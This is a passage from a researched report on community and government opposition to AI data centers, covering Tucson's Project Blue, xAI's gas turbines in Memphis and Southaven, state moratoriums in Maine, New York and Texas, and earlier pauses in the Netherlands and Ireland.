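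Tucson and Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, asked the commission to reconsider. Priest's *Arizona Corporation Commission silently rejects requests to reconsider Project Blue* reports that the commission let both requests lapse. Mayes had wanted a full hearing in which the city could question witnesses under oath. In February 2026 she appealed to a court, objecting to a clause that allows TEP and Beale to set rates between themselves. Winning might not stop the project, because the state has asked only that the commission remove the clause, according to her office's *Attorney General Mayes Appeals Arizona Corporation Commission's Approval*.

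The coalition's own lawsuit, filed in January 2026, could do more damage to the project. AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue opponents sue Pima County over alleged open meeting law violations* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to void the rezoning. They allege the county gave the buyer exclusive rights in September 2024 and had a term sheet by February 2025. Yet the agenda for the zoning commission's hearing that April presented a data center as just one possible use of the land. If the plaintiffs win, Beale will own the site without the zoning it relied on.

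### Building without city water

In April 2026, Tucson discovered that Beale's contractor, Ames Construction, had been trucking city water to the site to keep down dust. The city still controlled its hydrants, and Tucson Water revoked the contractor's meter on April 24, after Ames had used two acre-feet, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center* (2026). KGUN 9's *Gorilla snot and non-Tucson water to fight dust at Project Blue* reported that Ames then suspended most earth moving and that the county cited it for dust in May. A private recycling business also supplied water for a time but stopped in July after a public backlash, according to Cree's *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (2026).

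These interruptions probably delayed work by weeks rather than months, since crews were clearing desert again by mid-June. By the fall the brush was gone and Beale had its own wells. Bobcat Tucson Water, which owns the wells, has state permits to pump 96 acre-feet of groundwater a year.

### What the refusal changed

The council's vote against Project Blue barely delayed the land sale. Even if the project had gone smoothly, the council would not have voted on the final annexation until October 7, 2025, or on the site's city zoning until November 18. The sale closed about five weeks after the November date.

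The delay to the opening is harder to measure. According to the city's fact sheet, the first phase could be operating as soon as 2027, so finishing at the end of 2028 would be one to two years late. But the city's web page listed the schedule for that phase as 2026 to 2029, which would put the project on time. Beale was still aiming for 2027 in December 2025, four months after the refusal. The redesign, the loss of Amazon and the trouble over dust may have contributed to any later delay, but a developer without a customer also has its own reasons not to hurry.

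The effect on water is larger. The permits allow the wells to pump at most 22 percent of what the first phase would have used under the original design, and 11 percent of what the full campus would have used. The comparison is inexact because the earlier figures were averages, not maximums. The wells also draw on groundwater, whereas Beale would mostly have used treated wastewater and would have had to replace what it consumed. The canceled pipeline would have passed the city's Los Reales Sustainability Campus, which could have used reclaimed water in place of up to 306 acre-feet of drinking water a year. With that switch, the original project could eventually have been better for Tucson's drinking water supply than the present one. But Tucson stores some of its surplus reclaimed water underground for later use, so the original project could have left less to store.

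By refusing Project Blue, Tucson gave up its cap on the project's water use, the extra charge, the damages and the power to shut off the supply. It also gave up most of its expected tax revenue, while the county still received $20.8 million for the land. When the electricity contract came up, the city had to petition the regulator as an outsider. Lee had predicted this loss of leverage.

Still, approval might not have gotten residents a better project. Tucson could have negotiated the terms of a water-cooled data center for Amazon, but probably not a switch to air cooling, because Amazon would apparently have left. The refusal led to a design that uses far less water but left the city with no say over how Beale carries it out.

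The original site seems to have lost little computing capacity. TEP expects to supply 286 MW by 2028, according to *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. That is within the range the city published for the first phase. Air cooling will leave somewhat less of that power for the chips. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI's general conversion factors imply about 238 MW for computing at a typical Amazon site and 204 MW at most other companies' sites, though those factors cover all overhead, not only cooling.

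The second site is more likely to represent lost capacity. It was to be larger than the first and use the same pipeline, which Beale canceled after the vote. But it had no exact location, and Beale has other plans in the area. The company also won a vote on another project there in the week that the county approved the written commitments, according to AZBEX's *Beale Infrastructure Scores 2 Wins for Projects in Pima County*. Amazon can build elsewhere. So far, Beale has won approval on changed terms, possibly with a delay.

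### What the opponents think they won

The No Desert Data Center Coalition (2025) celebrated the August vote as protection for its "desert community" and credited the thousands of people who opposed the project. But it expected the fight to continue, and told Tucson Spotlight that Amazon, Beale and TEP "have a hard time taking no for an answer".

The coalition also did not accept the air-cooled version as a compromise. After the redesign, its members threatened to recall two supervisors and criticized the regulator for failing to protect TEP's other customers. When Amazon left, the coalition said that the AI bubble was about to burst and that the deal was "falling apart". If it is right about the bubble, even a modest delay could lead to cancellation, because Beale might never find enough customers to fill the site. Construction in late 2026 suggests that Beale expects to find them.

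The campaign also changed the rules for later projects. Tucson now requires large water users to apply for service and show how they will conserve water. Pima County must disclose the companies behind a project before any public vote, and Heinz told the Arizona Daily Star that the public would get 90 days' notice of the details, including the end user. But these rules did not cover older agreements. In September 2026, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reported that one of those agreements had concealed another proposed data center, near the town of Sahuarita. The supervisors were due to consider closing this gap the following week.

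## xAI's data centers in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, came to Memphis, Tennessee, to build Colossus, a data center for training its chatbot, Grok. xAI chose a former Electrolux factory on industrial land, so it did not need the city council to rezone the site. Councilwoman Rhonda Logan said in 2026 that the council could control only land use, and that Musk had been able to come only because of the industrial zoning, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*.

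### Gas turbines in place of a grid connection

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 2024. By early September the site had about 139 MW of IT power. Utilities had told Musk's team that it would take years to power its first cluster of chips, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. xAI brought in mobile gas generators instead, starting in June 2024. By May 2025 the site was also drawing 150 MW from the grid, and satellite images suggest that the grid supply later doubled.

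The generators needed an air permit, which opponents could contest. The Shelby County Health Department approved the permit in July 2025, after long protests and about 13 months after the first generators arrived, according to Urban Renewal Atlas' *South Memphis*. It covered 15 turbines, although aerial photographs had at one point shown 35. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a nonprofit legal group, appealed within the month on behalf of two local groups and the Memphis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organization.

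By May 2026, only 12 turbines remained. Cleanview attributes the reduction to the new grid connection, which xAI had wanted anyway, so the reduction is weak evidence that the protests worked.

### A power plant across the state line

In February 2025 an xAI affiliate bought 186 acres for a second data center, Colossus 2, in Whitehaven, a Memphis neighborhood next to the Mississippi border. xAI and the city's utility discussed a supply of up to 1.1 GW, but in May 2026 Colossus 2 still had no grid power. Instead, xAI bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, and filled it with gas turbines on trailers, which send electricity across the border to Memphis.

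Colossus 1 stayed in Memphis, and xAI built Colossus 2 there as planned. The new power generation went to Mississippi, and xAI later added a former warehouse in Southaven to the campus. *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, by the research group AI Now Institute, is therefore only partly right when it describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved over the state line, where it affected the same people.

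xAI's reason for choosing Southaven is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have wanted faster approval. The timing fits, since turbines appeared in Southaven in the summer of 2025, around the time Shelby County was deciding on the Memphis permit. But the old power plant also had high-voltage lines, which would have made the site attractive without any protests.

The move to Mississippi gave xAI a different regulator. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits. It considered them mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. SELC argues that federal law treats them as stationary because they cannot move under their own power.

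Under this exemption the plant grew from 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 to 27 by the end of the year, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. According to Cleanview, the groups that sued in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines, but the state then confirmed 46. By July, Mississippi regulators counted 69, and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 MW, as Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*.

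Mississippi did require permits for the permanent plant meant to replace the unpermitted trailers. In March 2026 it approved 41 generators totaling about 1.2 GW, and SELC appealed in April. When installation of the permanent turbines ran late, the state let xAI keep some of the temporary ones for another five months, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026).

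### Noise and exhaust

Neighbors in Southaven hear a constant drone. Gaffney writes that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. Taylor Logsdon, who bought a $79,000 house nearby before the turbines came, said that the noise keeps her children awake and that she doubts the family could afford to move. Other residents have filed a proposed class action over the noise. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies want the court to dismiss several claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories".

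The NAACP's main complaint is about nitrogen oxides, gases that contribute to smog and harm the lungs. It estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year. After the plant grew, the NAACP's lawyers put its potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons, along with more than 400 tons of fine particles (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). Actual emissions may be lower than these figures.

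Two satellite studies come closer to measuring the actual emissions. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) compared nitrogen dioxide within 20 km of the plant before and after it began operating. It estimated that turbines without catalytic exhaust cleaning emitted about 0.93 ± 0.18 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 100 MW of turbines running all year would emit roughly 800 metric tons. The estimate depends on how many turbines were in place at each date, which was hard to establish.

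The second study, *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), found that nitrogen dioxide over the area rose by about half as the plant expanded. This was the most anomalous increase since 2020 among 656 U.S. urban locations. About 116,000 people, most of them Black, live in the affected area. Two-thirds of the residents are in Tennessee, whose regulators had no authority over the plant.

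Both studies measured nitrogen dioxide in the whole column of air above the ground, so they do not directly show how much people inhaled. An official ground-level monitor could show this, but the affected area has none for that gas. The measurements make the complaints about pollution hard to dismiss, but they cannot show that the plant made a particular person ill.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The federal Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters if they first give notice. The NAACP and its Mississippi conference notified xAI on February 13, 2026, and sued 60 days later. They want a court to order pollution controls and stop xAI from running the turbines without permits. On May 6 they asked for an emergency order, and their lawyers said xAI had added turbines since receiving the notice, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution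 suit* (2026).

xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. It also argued that it had relied on Mississippi's view that they were exempt.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that only the government should control enforcement of the act and that the data center mattered to national security. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. The Pentagon had a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

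On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but refused to let it end the case. The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has the power to end the case (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's request for dismissal. She found that Mississippi had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but that the court was not bound by that position (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Brown wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted.

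That weakens one of the state's two reasons for exempting the turbines, but it did not settle whether xAI must pay penalties or switch anything off.

### Growth during the dispute

The capacity of the two sites rose throughout these disputes. The figures below are Epoch AI's estimates of IT power.

| Date | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 139 MW | None | Generators already in Memphis |
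| February 2025 | 278 MW | Land clearing | Protests over the Memphis turbines |
| July 2025 | 340 MW | Under construction | Shelby County approves the permit and SELC appeals |
| October 2025 | 268 MW | 239 MW | Southaven turbines running under the exemption |
| April 2026 | 340 MW | 490 MW | NAACP sues |
| June 2026 | 340 MW | 946 MW | Justice Department seeks dismissal |

Estimated capacity fell only once, at Colossus 1 in the autumn of 2025, while xAI was replacing cooling equipment, and the drop lasted at most a few months. Colossus 2 took less than 16 months from land clearing to reach 946 MW, while Amazon's campus at New Carlisle took about 22 months to reach 626 MW. xAI had the advantage of starting with an existing building, but it still seems unlikely that opponents caused a long delay. The estimates rely on occasional satellite images, so they would not show a delay of a few weeks.

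In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW, which made it the second-largest AI data center it tracks. That estimate dates from June, so the site may have kept growing after that. Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1,531 MW in early 2027.

The data centers' owner and main users changed during the dispute, for reasons unrelated to it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, and now calls its AI business SpaceXAI. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1 and said the extra capacity would let it raise usage limits for its products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of signal delays and mismatched chips, according to Constantin's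 *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Colossus 2 now serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as SpaceXAI, which trains Grok there.

### Why it was hard to stop

xAI built faster than the law could respond. When the NAACP gave notice in February 2026, Colossus 2 had about 239 MW. By the time Brown ruled on the government's request eight months later, it had about four times as much. Opponents of a proposed building can ask a council to wait, but here they had to persuade a judge to shut down equipment that customers were already using.

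Financial penalties alone would probably not change that. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated all 69 turbines as separate violations and imposed the maximum, the total would be about $8.6 million a day. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for its share of the two sites, or about $41 million a day.

On-site power spared xAI the wait for a utility, which elsewhere can hold up a data center for years. But it also made the project easier to stop, because Colossus 2 depends on one power plant with a disputed legal status. If xAI's statement to the court is accurate, an order to turn off the turbines would shut down one of the largest AI data centers in the world. This gives the NAACP more leverage than most data center opponents have had, if it can win the order before the permanent plant is ready.

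Even then, the result might be approval on changed terms, because the NAACP is asking for permits and pollution controls, and the company could obtain both. SpaceX also has other places to build. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) counts 3.6 GW under construction across several of the company's sites.

Support from government mattered at least as much as speed. Mississippi exempted the turbines and then let them stay longer, and the Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit. The state border divided the remaining opposition. Most of the people exposed to the pollution live in Tennessee, so they cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who oversee the plant, and Shelby County's health department has no authority in Southaven.

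Memphis officials could weigh the complaints against the tax revenue from Colossus. The city has agreed to spend 25 percent of that revenue within five miles of the site. The council's agenda proposed dividing $3.3 million from the 2026 fiscal year among nine projects, including $1.4 million for home repairs and other housing needs. Shutting down Colossus would end this source of funding for the residents who benefit.

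### A 135-day pause

The council began considering a moratorium after residents learned of a surprise fourth data center in the area (Blackmore, 2026, *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk's Data Center Boom*). The proposal passed the first of three votes on August 18, 2026. Before the second vote, the council's attorney questioned whether the proposal was legal, according to The Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall*. *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) reports that a meeting in early October led to protests, calls to the police and a fist fight.

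On October 20 the moratorium failed on a 6–6 tie. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* gives its final length as one year, while West Kentucky Star and Gainor and Reiss give 18 months. The council then voted 7–5 to halt data center approvals for 135 days. It plans to review zoning and other rules during the halt, which would last until early March 2027 if it began that night.

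The pause could affect the next data center in Memphis, especially if the council stops allowing data centers by right on industrial land. It does not close the two already running there, and it does not apply in Southaven. Some supporters of the longer moratorium did not ask for the running data centers to close. Johnathan Isom, who cofounded a community service group, told the council that the city needed time to study the risks and set up protections.

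In Nashville, also in Tennessee, a city council moratorium halted a project at an earlier stage, after a subsidiary of DC BLOX had applied to build a data center near the city's zoo. The council also agreed to take the land through eminent domain, the government's power to buy property without the owner's consent. The company sued in federal court, which initially ruled against it, but said it would file an amended complaint.

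## Statewide pauses in Maine, New York and Texas

A developer that loses a vote in one county can often apply in another. A statewide pause prevents this, although the developer can still cross the state line, as xAI did with its turbines. By June 2026, lawmakers in 14 states had considered such a pause, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026), a policy research group in New York. Virginia's bill would have applied to data centers as small as 1 MW, while bills in Oklahoma, Minnesota and Vermont covered only those of at least 100 MW.

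Maine's legislature passed a data center pause, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor imposed one by executive order. The governor of Texas paused grid connections and then environmental permits, and lifted the pause on permits after losing an election.

| Measure | What it covered | Intended length | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine: LD 307 | Data centers of more than 20 MW | Until November 2027 | Vetoed on April 24 |
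| New York: Executive Order 62 | New data centers, with a threshold of 50 MW | Up to a year from July 14, 2026 | Due to end by July 2027 |
| Texas: grid pause of August 3 | The grid operator's approval to switch on data centers of 75 MW or more | Until the operator has verified which projects qualify for its grid study | Verification report due on December 10 |
| Texas: permit freeze of September 21 | Air and stormwater permits for data center projects | Until two state audits were complete | Permits resumed by November 16 |

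### Maine's bill and the mill in Jay

Maine's LD 307 was the first statewide moratorium on data centers to pass a legislature. Lawmakers passed it in April 2026, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24. Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development already under way at the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay.

Unlike the councils in Birmingham and Independence, Maine's legislators did not exempt the project already under way, and no pause took effect. The version Mills wanted would have exempted that project and applied only to later ones, so its effect on computing capacity would have depended on how many developers wanted to build in Maine before November 2027.

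It is hard to say how much local opposition contributed to the bill. There was some in the city of Bangor, which adopted its own restriction. But the Rockefeller Institute of Government attributes the state bills in general to concerns about energy, water, noise and air pollution, which include both neighbors' complaints and worries about the grid.

### New York's one-year pause

New York's legislature passed a moratorium on June 4, 2026. It would have stopped the siting, construction or opening of data centers of 20 MW or more for one year, down from three years in the original bill. It would also have required the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to report on how many data centers the state had, how much electricity and water they used, and how they affected monthly electricity and gas rates. The final report was due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, so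 a one-year pause starting when the bill became law would have ended at least six months before the report was due. Industry representatives objected that even a temporary moratorium could lead data center companies to think they were not welcome in New York.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 on July 14. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) describes it as the country's first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centers. The order has a 50 MW threshold, lasts up to a year, and requires an impact study.

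The higher threshold spares data centers of between 20 and 50 MW, but it makes no difference to the projects that had drawn protests. The Rockefeller Institute of Government described five large proposals in June:

| Place | Planned size | Position in early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Massena | 635 MW | Under review by the planning board |
| Lysander | 300 MW | Town had adopted a six-month moratorium |
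| Tonawanda | 300 MW | On hold because of a backlog at the grid operator |
| Ilion | 200 MW | Developer had applied to a state cleanup program |
| Albany | 180 MW | No permit applications yet |

All five exceed 50 MW, and they total about 1.6 GW. How much the order delays each project depends on which approvals the project still needs and when it would otherwise have needed them. The Albany developer, for example, could spend much of the year preparing applications.

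Local opposition helped to produce the New York pause. More than 350 residents attended the May meeting where Lysander's town board unanimously adopted its moratorium. On June 1, St. Lawrence County, where the Massena project would be built, urged all its municipalities to consider moratoriums. Two days later, hundreds of people came to a public meeting about the Tonawanda project, and some asked for a statewide moratorium. Their State Assembly member, Bill Conrad, then said he would cosponsor legislation for one. The legislature voted the next day, so that meeting can hardly have caused the bill, but Conrad's response suggests how a dispute about one site can turn into support for a state law.

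The Tonawanda application had stalled at the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's grid, before the legislature voted or Hochul acted. If that backlog lasts as long as the pause, the pause will not add to the project's delay. The developer called the delay temporary and said it still planned to build.

### How Texas went from an audit to a permit freeze

Texas had spent a decade attracting data centers. In 2015 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed a law that exempts large data center projects from sales tax on eligible purchases for 20 years. In November 2025, at an event where Google announced a $40 billion investment, Abbott called the state the "epicenter of AI development".

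Opposition grew through 2026 in both Republican and Democratic communities, but counties had little power to act on it. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) asked legislators to give counties more authority over data centers, so that they would no longer have to use development agreements or financial incentives as leverage. Opponents therefore had good reason to press the governor, who was up for reelection in November.

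On June 10, Abbott told the state's utility regulator, the Public Utility Commission, and its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to make data centers pay in full for the electrical infrastructure they need. At a campaign stop on June 30, he called for a ban on AI data centers in rural neighborhoods and an end to the tax break. In July, the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson, replied with a list of what the agencies had already done and asked the legislature for more authority over the industry (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

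On August 3, Abbott ordered the two bodies to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could move forward. *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) cites more than 474 GW of requests to connect to the grid, about 90 percent of them from data centers. All the requests together come to over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Each developer had to disclose its tax breaks, its expected power and water use, its owners, and its plans to limit noise, light and traffic.

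ERCOT responded the same day. It was preparing Batch Zero, a one-time study of how the large users waiting to connect would affect the grid's reliability, and it postponed the final decision on how to classify each of them. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency facilities of 75 MW or more permission to energize, or start drawing grid power. ERCOT (2026) told the commission on August 20 that the halt would affect 17 sites through the end of the year. These sites had completed every other step in its process, and their combined peak demand over five years was 6,608 MW. Many of them would presumably have drawn less than their peak at first.

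The August pause had large exemptions. Sites of 25 to 75 MW could still connect, and in April, 157 data center and cryptocurrency projects of that size were waiting, with a total demand of about 8,766 MW. According to TechSpot, projects that supplied their own power were also exempt because they did not need the grid.

ERCOT also tried to keep the audit from disrupting later schedules. A large site must be included in one of ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments before it can energize, and it normally needs a final classification to be included. The commission agreed to accept a conditional classification instead. Without that exception, six sites totaling 1,959 MW could not have connected on schedule in early 2027, and up to 17 more, totaling 6,874 MW, could have missed their dates in the following quarter.

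Critics across the political spectrum thought the measure was weak. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle". Public Citizen told legislators that Texas had no real moratorium and that nothing Abbott had said or done amounted to real change.

On September 21, Abbott extended the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ). He told TCEQ to issue no air pollution or construction stormwater permits to data center projects until they had completed ERCOT's audit and another by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. This order covered projects that the August pause had missed, because on-site gas turbines need air permits.

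In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance discovered that TCEQ's automated filing system was still approving construction permits for some data centers despite the freeze. The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut down the electronic system and made applicants file on paper so that its staff could review each application.

### The restart after the election

Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on November 3. Hinojosa had called the moratorium a "scam" and warned that Abbott would probably lift it the day after the election. The notice from his office reached TCEQ on November 13, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, eight weeks after the freeze began.

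The stated reason for resuming permits was that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. By November 5 it had answers from 433 of 465 projects, which it considered enough for a statistically meaningful analysis. It had not yet published that analysis, but planned to file its findings on December 10 and discuss them with the utility commission on December 17, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott had justified the freeze in September by saying that TCEQ would need to consider the audit results when it decided on permits, but TCEQ resumed permitting almost four weeks before those results were due.

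One of the first approvals was an air permit for a gas-fired power plant at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley, where SpaceX has proposed a $24 billion data center. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 MW. A large project of this kind could avoid the August pause but not the September freeze.

In early December, TCEQ is issuing permits as usual. ERCOT's halt on energizing large data centers is separate and ends when ERCOT finishes auditing which sites qualify for the Batch Zero study. Its report on the audit is also due on December 10. Sites that fail the audit or do not respond will lose their place in the study. ERCOT was supposed to deliver the study's results by April 9, 2027, but in August it did not know how long the audit would delay them. Walton (2026) reported in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* that the delay was also holding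 up ERCOT's long-term demand forecast and the reliability assessment that depends on it.

Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027. She promised a moratorium on "any new permits" until the legislature passes laws that protect households from higher bills, ban nondisclosure agreements, end subsidies and give communities a say over where data centers go. As governor she can replace Abbott's directives and choose the chairs of TCEQ and the utility commission. Since the election she has reassured businesses, telling CNN that she doesn't hate data centers but does hate how they take advantage of Texas.

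Developers have about nine weeks to obtain permits between the restart and Hinojosa's inauguration. A moratorium on new permits would probably not affect those already issued, much as local pauses exempt projects that filed in time. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect what they call Abbott's "lame-duck-permitting push" to lead Democrats to demand a firmer stand from Hinojosa, which would make an early deal with developers less likely.

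### Why a pause in Texas matters more

Texas has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the AI infrastructure planned in the United States is due to go there, according to research cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). The 17 sites that ERCOT held in August had about four times the combined planned capacity of the five New York proposals and were much further along. A delay can leave finished equipment idle at a site that needs only permission to switch on, whereas a delayed proposal may lose only planning time.

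Texas has offered land, tax breaks and quick access to power, and it is also one of the main places a developer would go if another state, such as Maine or New York, turned it away. A developer that cannot build in Texas has to find another state able to supply power on a similar scale, which is harder if several states pause at once. On October 9, Oregon extended an earlier freeze to cover air and water-discharge permits for data centers. The freeze runs through July 1, 2027.

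The research firm SemiAnalysis made the strongest case that Texas could affect national construction. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, published on November 1, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) called a prolonged freeze at TCEQ the biggest risk to the American buildout, because Texas accounts for close to 30 percent of the new capacity in their model's forecast for 2028. They were less worried about 2027, since most of the capacity due that year was already under construction.

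Their argument depends on how long the freeze lasts. They expected some projects to stay on schedule if approvals restarted around December. If approvals had stayed on hold until the legislative session ended on May 31, the freeze would have lasted about eight months, and waiting for new laws to take effect in late summer would have made it close to a year. TCEQ restarted approvals a little earlier than in their mildest case, so the eight-week freeze alone probably didn't delay many projects by much.

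Hinojosa could bring back the risk of a freeze. A new one starting on January 19 would last a little over four months if it ended with the legislative session, or more than seven if it ran until September 1, when laws passed in the spring would generally take effect. A special session or a deal with developers could end it sooner in either case.

Barkin and colleagues worry less about candidates who would impose conditions on data centers than about those who would pause them. A developer can pay for a grid upgrade, change its cooling system or negotiate with the community, and then build. Texas may well impose such conditions whatever Hinojosa does about permits. Twenty-three state senators, including Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, support a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption. Repeal would make building in Texas more expensive but would not require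 developers to wait.

### Public anger and a crowded grid

Grid limits largely explain the August audit. No operator could connect 474 GW to a system whose record peak is less than a fifth of that, and ERCOT had set up Batch Zero before Abbott's order. Some delay was likely anyway because ERCOT had already fallen behind in reviewing the technical models that developers submit. Only about 18 percent of the 290 models it had reviewed were acceptable the first time.

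But ERCOT could have sorted out that queue without holding back sites that had finished every other step. Grid limits also don't explain why the audit covered noise, lighting and distance from neighbors. They explain the September freeze even less well, since it stopped stormwater permits and applied to power plants that would have kept data centers off the grid. Water shortages might justify part of the freeze, and Abbott did cite the state's water audit. Public anger seems to explain the rest better. The Texas Tribune (2026) linked the August order to a growing backlash across the state, and Cobler described the September order as the latest in a series of steps before the election.

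Sempra's executives supported the August pause even though the company has a lot to gain from new data centers. They cited the need for a lasting settlement as public opposition grew, according to Penrod (2026), in *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*. Sempra is the parent of Oncor, a Texas utility with nearly 300 GW of potential new demand in its pipeline.

The timing also suggests that the election played a part. ERCOT said in August that it would let no large data center come online until after the November vote, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The audit's timetable could explain that delay, but not TCEQ's restart, which came ten days after Abbott's defeat and before ERCOT had reported.

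The two causes also overlap, because many residents objected to data centers over their effect on the grid. Texans who fought projects feared blackouts as well as pollution and water shortages, and protesters in Tonawanda, New York, complained about utility costs as well as noise and contaminated land. A new power plant, or a rule that makes data centers pay their own grid costs, might satisfy some of them. Neither would help households that object to turbines next door, and on-site gas plants relieve the grid but give those households another reason to object.

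## Earlier pauses in the Netherlands, Dublin and Singapore

Most of the American pauses began in 2026, so it is too early to know where the refused data centers will end up. Restrictions in the Netherlands, Ireland and Singapore are several years older. Residents were the main force only in the Netherlands, where voters turned against a data center that Meta had planned near the town of Zeewolde. Ireland's energy regulator and Singapore's government acted on their own concerns about electricity, land and climate targets, so those two cases provide evidence about the effects of restrictions but not of protest.

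### Meta's withdrawal from Zeewolde

In early 2021 Meta announced plans for a data center with five computer halls on 166 hectares just outside Zeewolde. It would have been the largest in the Netherlands. Supporters pointed to jobs and tax revenue. Opponents thought the project was far too big for a small village and worried about its power consumption and waste heat, according to NL Times' *Court strikes down Meta's data center plans in Zeewolde* (2023). In December 2021 the council changed the zoning to allow the project.

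Meta still needed the land, and the Dutch state owned nearly half of it. A week after the council's vote, the Senate passed a motion to suspend the sale until the government had a detailed strategy for data centers, as DutchNews reported in *Senate throws spanner in works of Facebook’s giant data centre plans* (2021).

In the March 2022 local election, Leefbaar Zeewolde, a party that opposed the data center, doubled its seats to ten and won a one-seat majority. Its leader, Tom Zonneveld, credited the victory to the party's position on Meta but expected the zoning to be very difficult to reverse, according to NL Times' *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results* (2022). Days later, the Senate passed another motion. It asked the government to use its legal powers to temporarily stop the zoning plan from being carried out, according to a minister's letter in the Eerste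 Kamer's *Kabinetsaanpak Klimaatbeleid* (2022).

Meta put its Zeewolde project on hold after the local election and dropped it in July, as DutchNews reported in *'Not a good match'* (2022). The research organization TNO was still assessing an adapted version in April 2022, according to a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2022), so CoStar's *How a small Dutch town stood up to Meta and won* seems to go too far in crediting the Senate with having all but killed the plan the previous December. The Senate's motion held up the land sale long enough for Zeewolde's voters to replace the council that had approved the project, and Meta left before it was clear whether the new council could undo the zoning. In September 2023 a court struck down the plan, so no other company can revive it.

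The dispute also contributed to national rules. In February 2022 the Dutch government stopped permits for new data centers for nine months, but it exempted Zeewolde because the plans there were already well advanced, according to *Facebook will not open a data center in Zeewolde after all*, a timeline of the dispute. The government wanted to allow large data centers only where offshore wind power comes ashore. In June it sent parliament a draft decree with siting rules for hyperscale data centers.

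It is unclear whether Meta canceled the planned capacity or built it elsewhere. The withdrawal statement that CoStar quoted named no replacement site, and a company with data centers in many countries can make up for lost capacity by expanding several of them. In either case, the data center was not yet running, and Meta lost about a year and a half of planning.

### Ireland's halt on grid connections

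Data centers used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 21 percent in 2023, and they accounted for 85 percent of the growth in demand, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by the country's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). Most Irish data centers are in and around Dublin, so the strain on the grid is greatest there.

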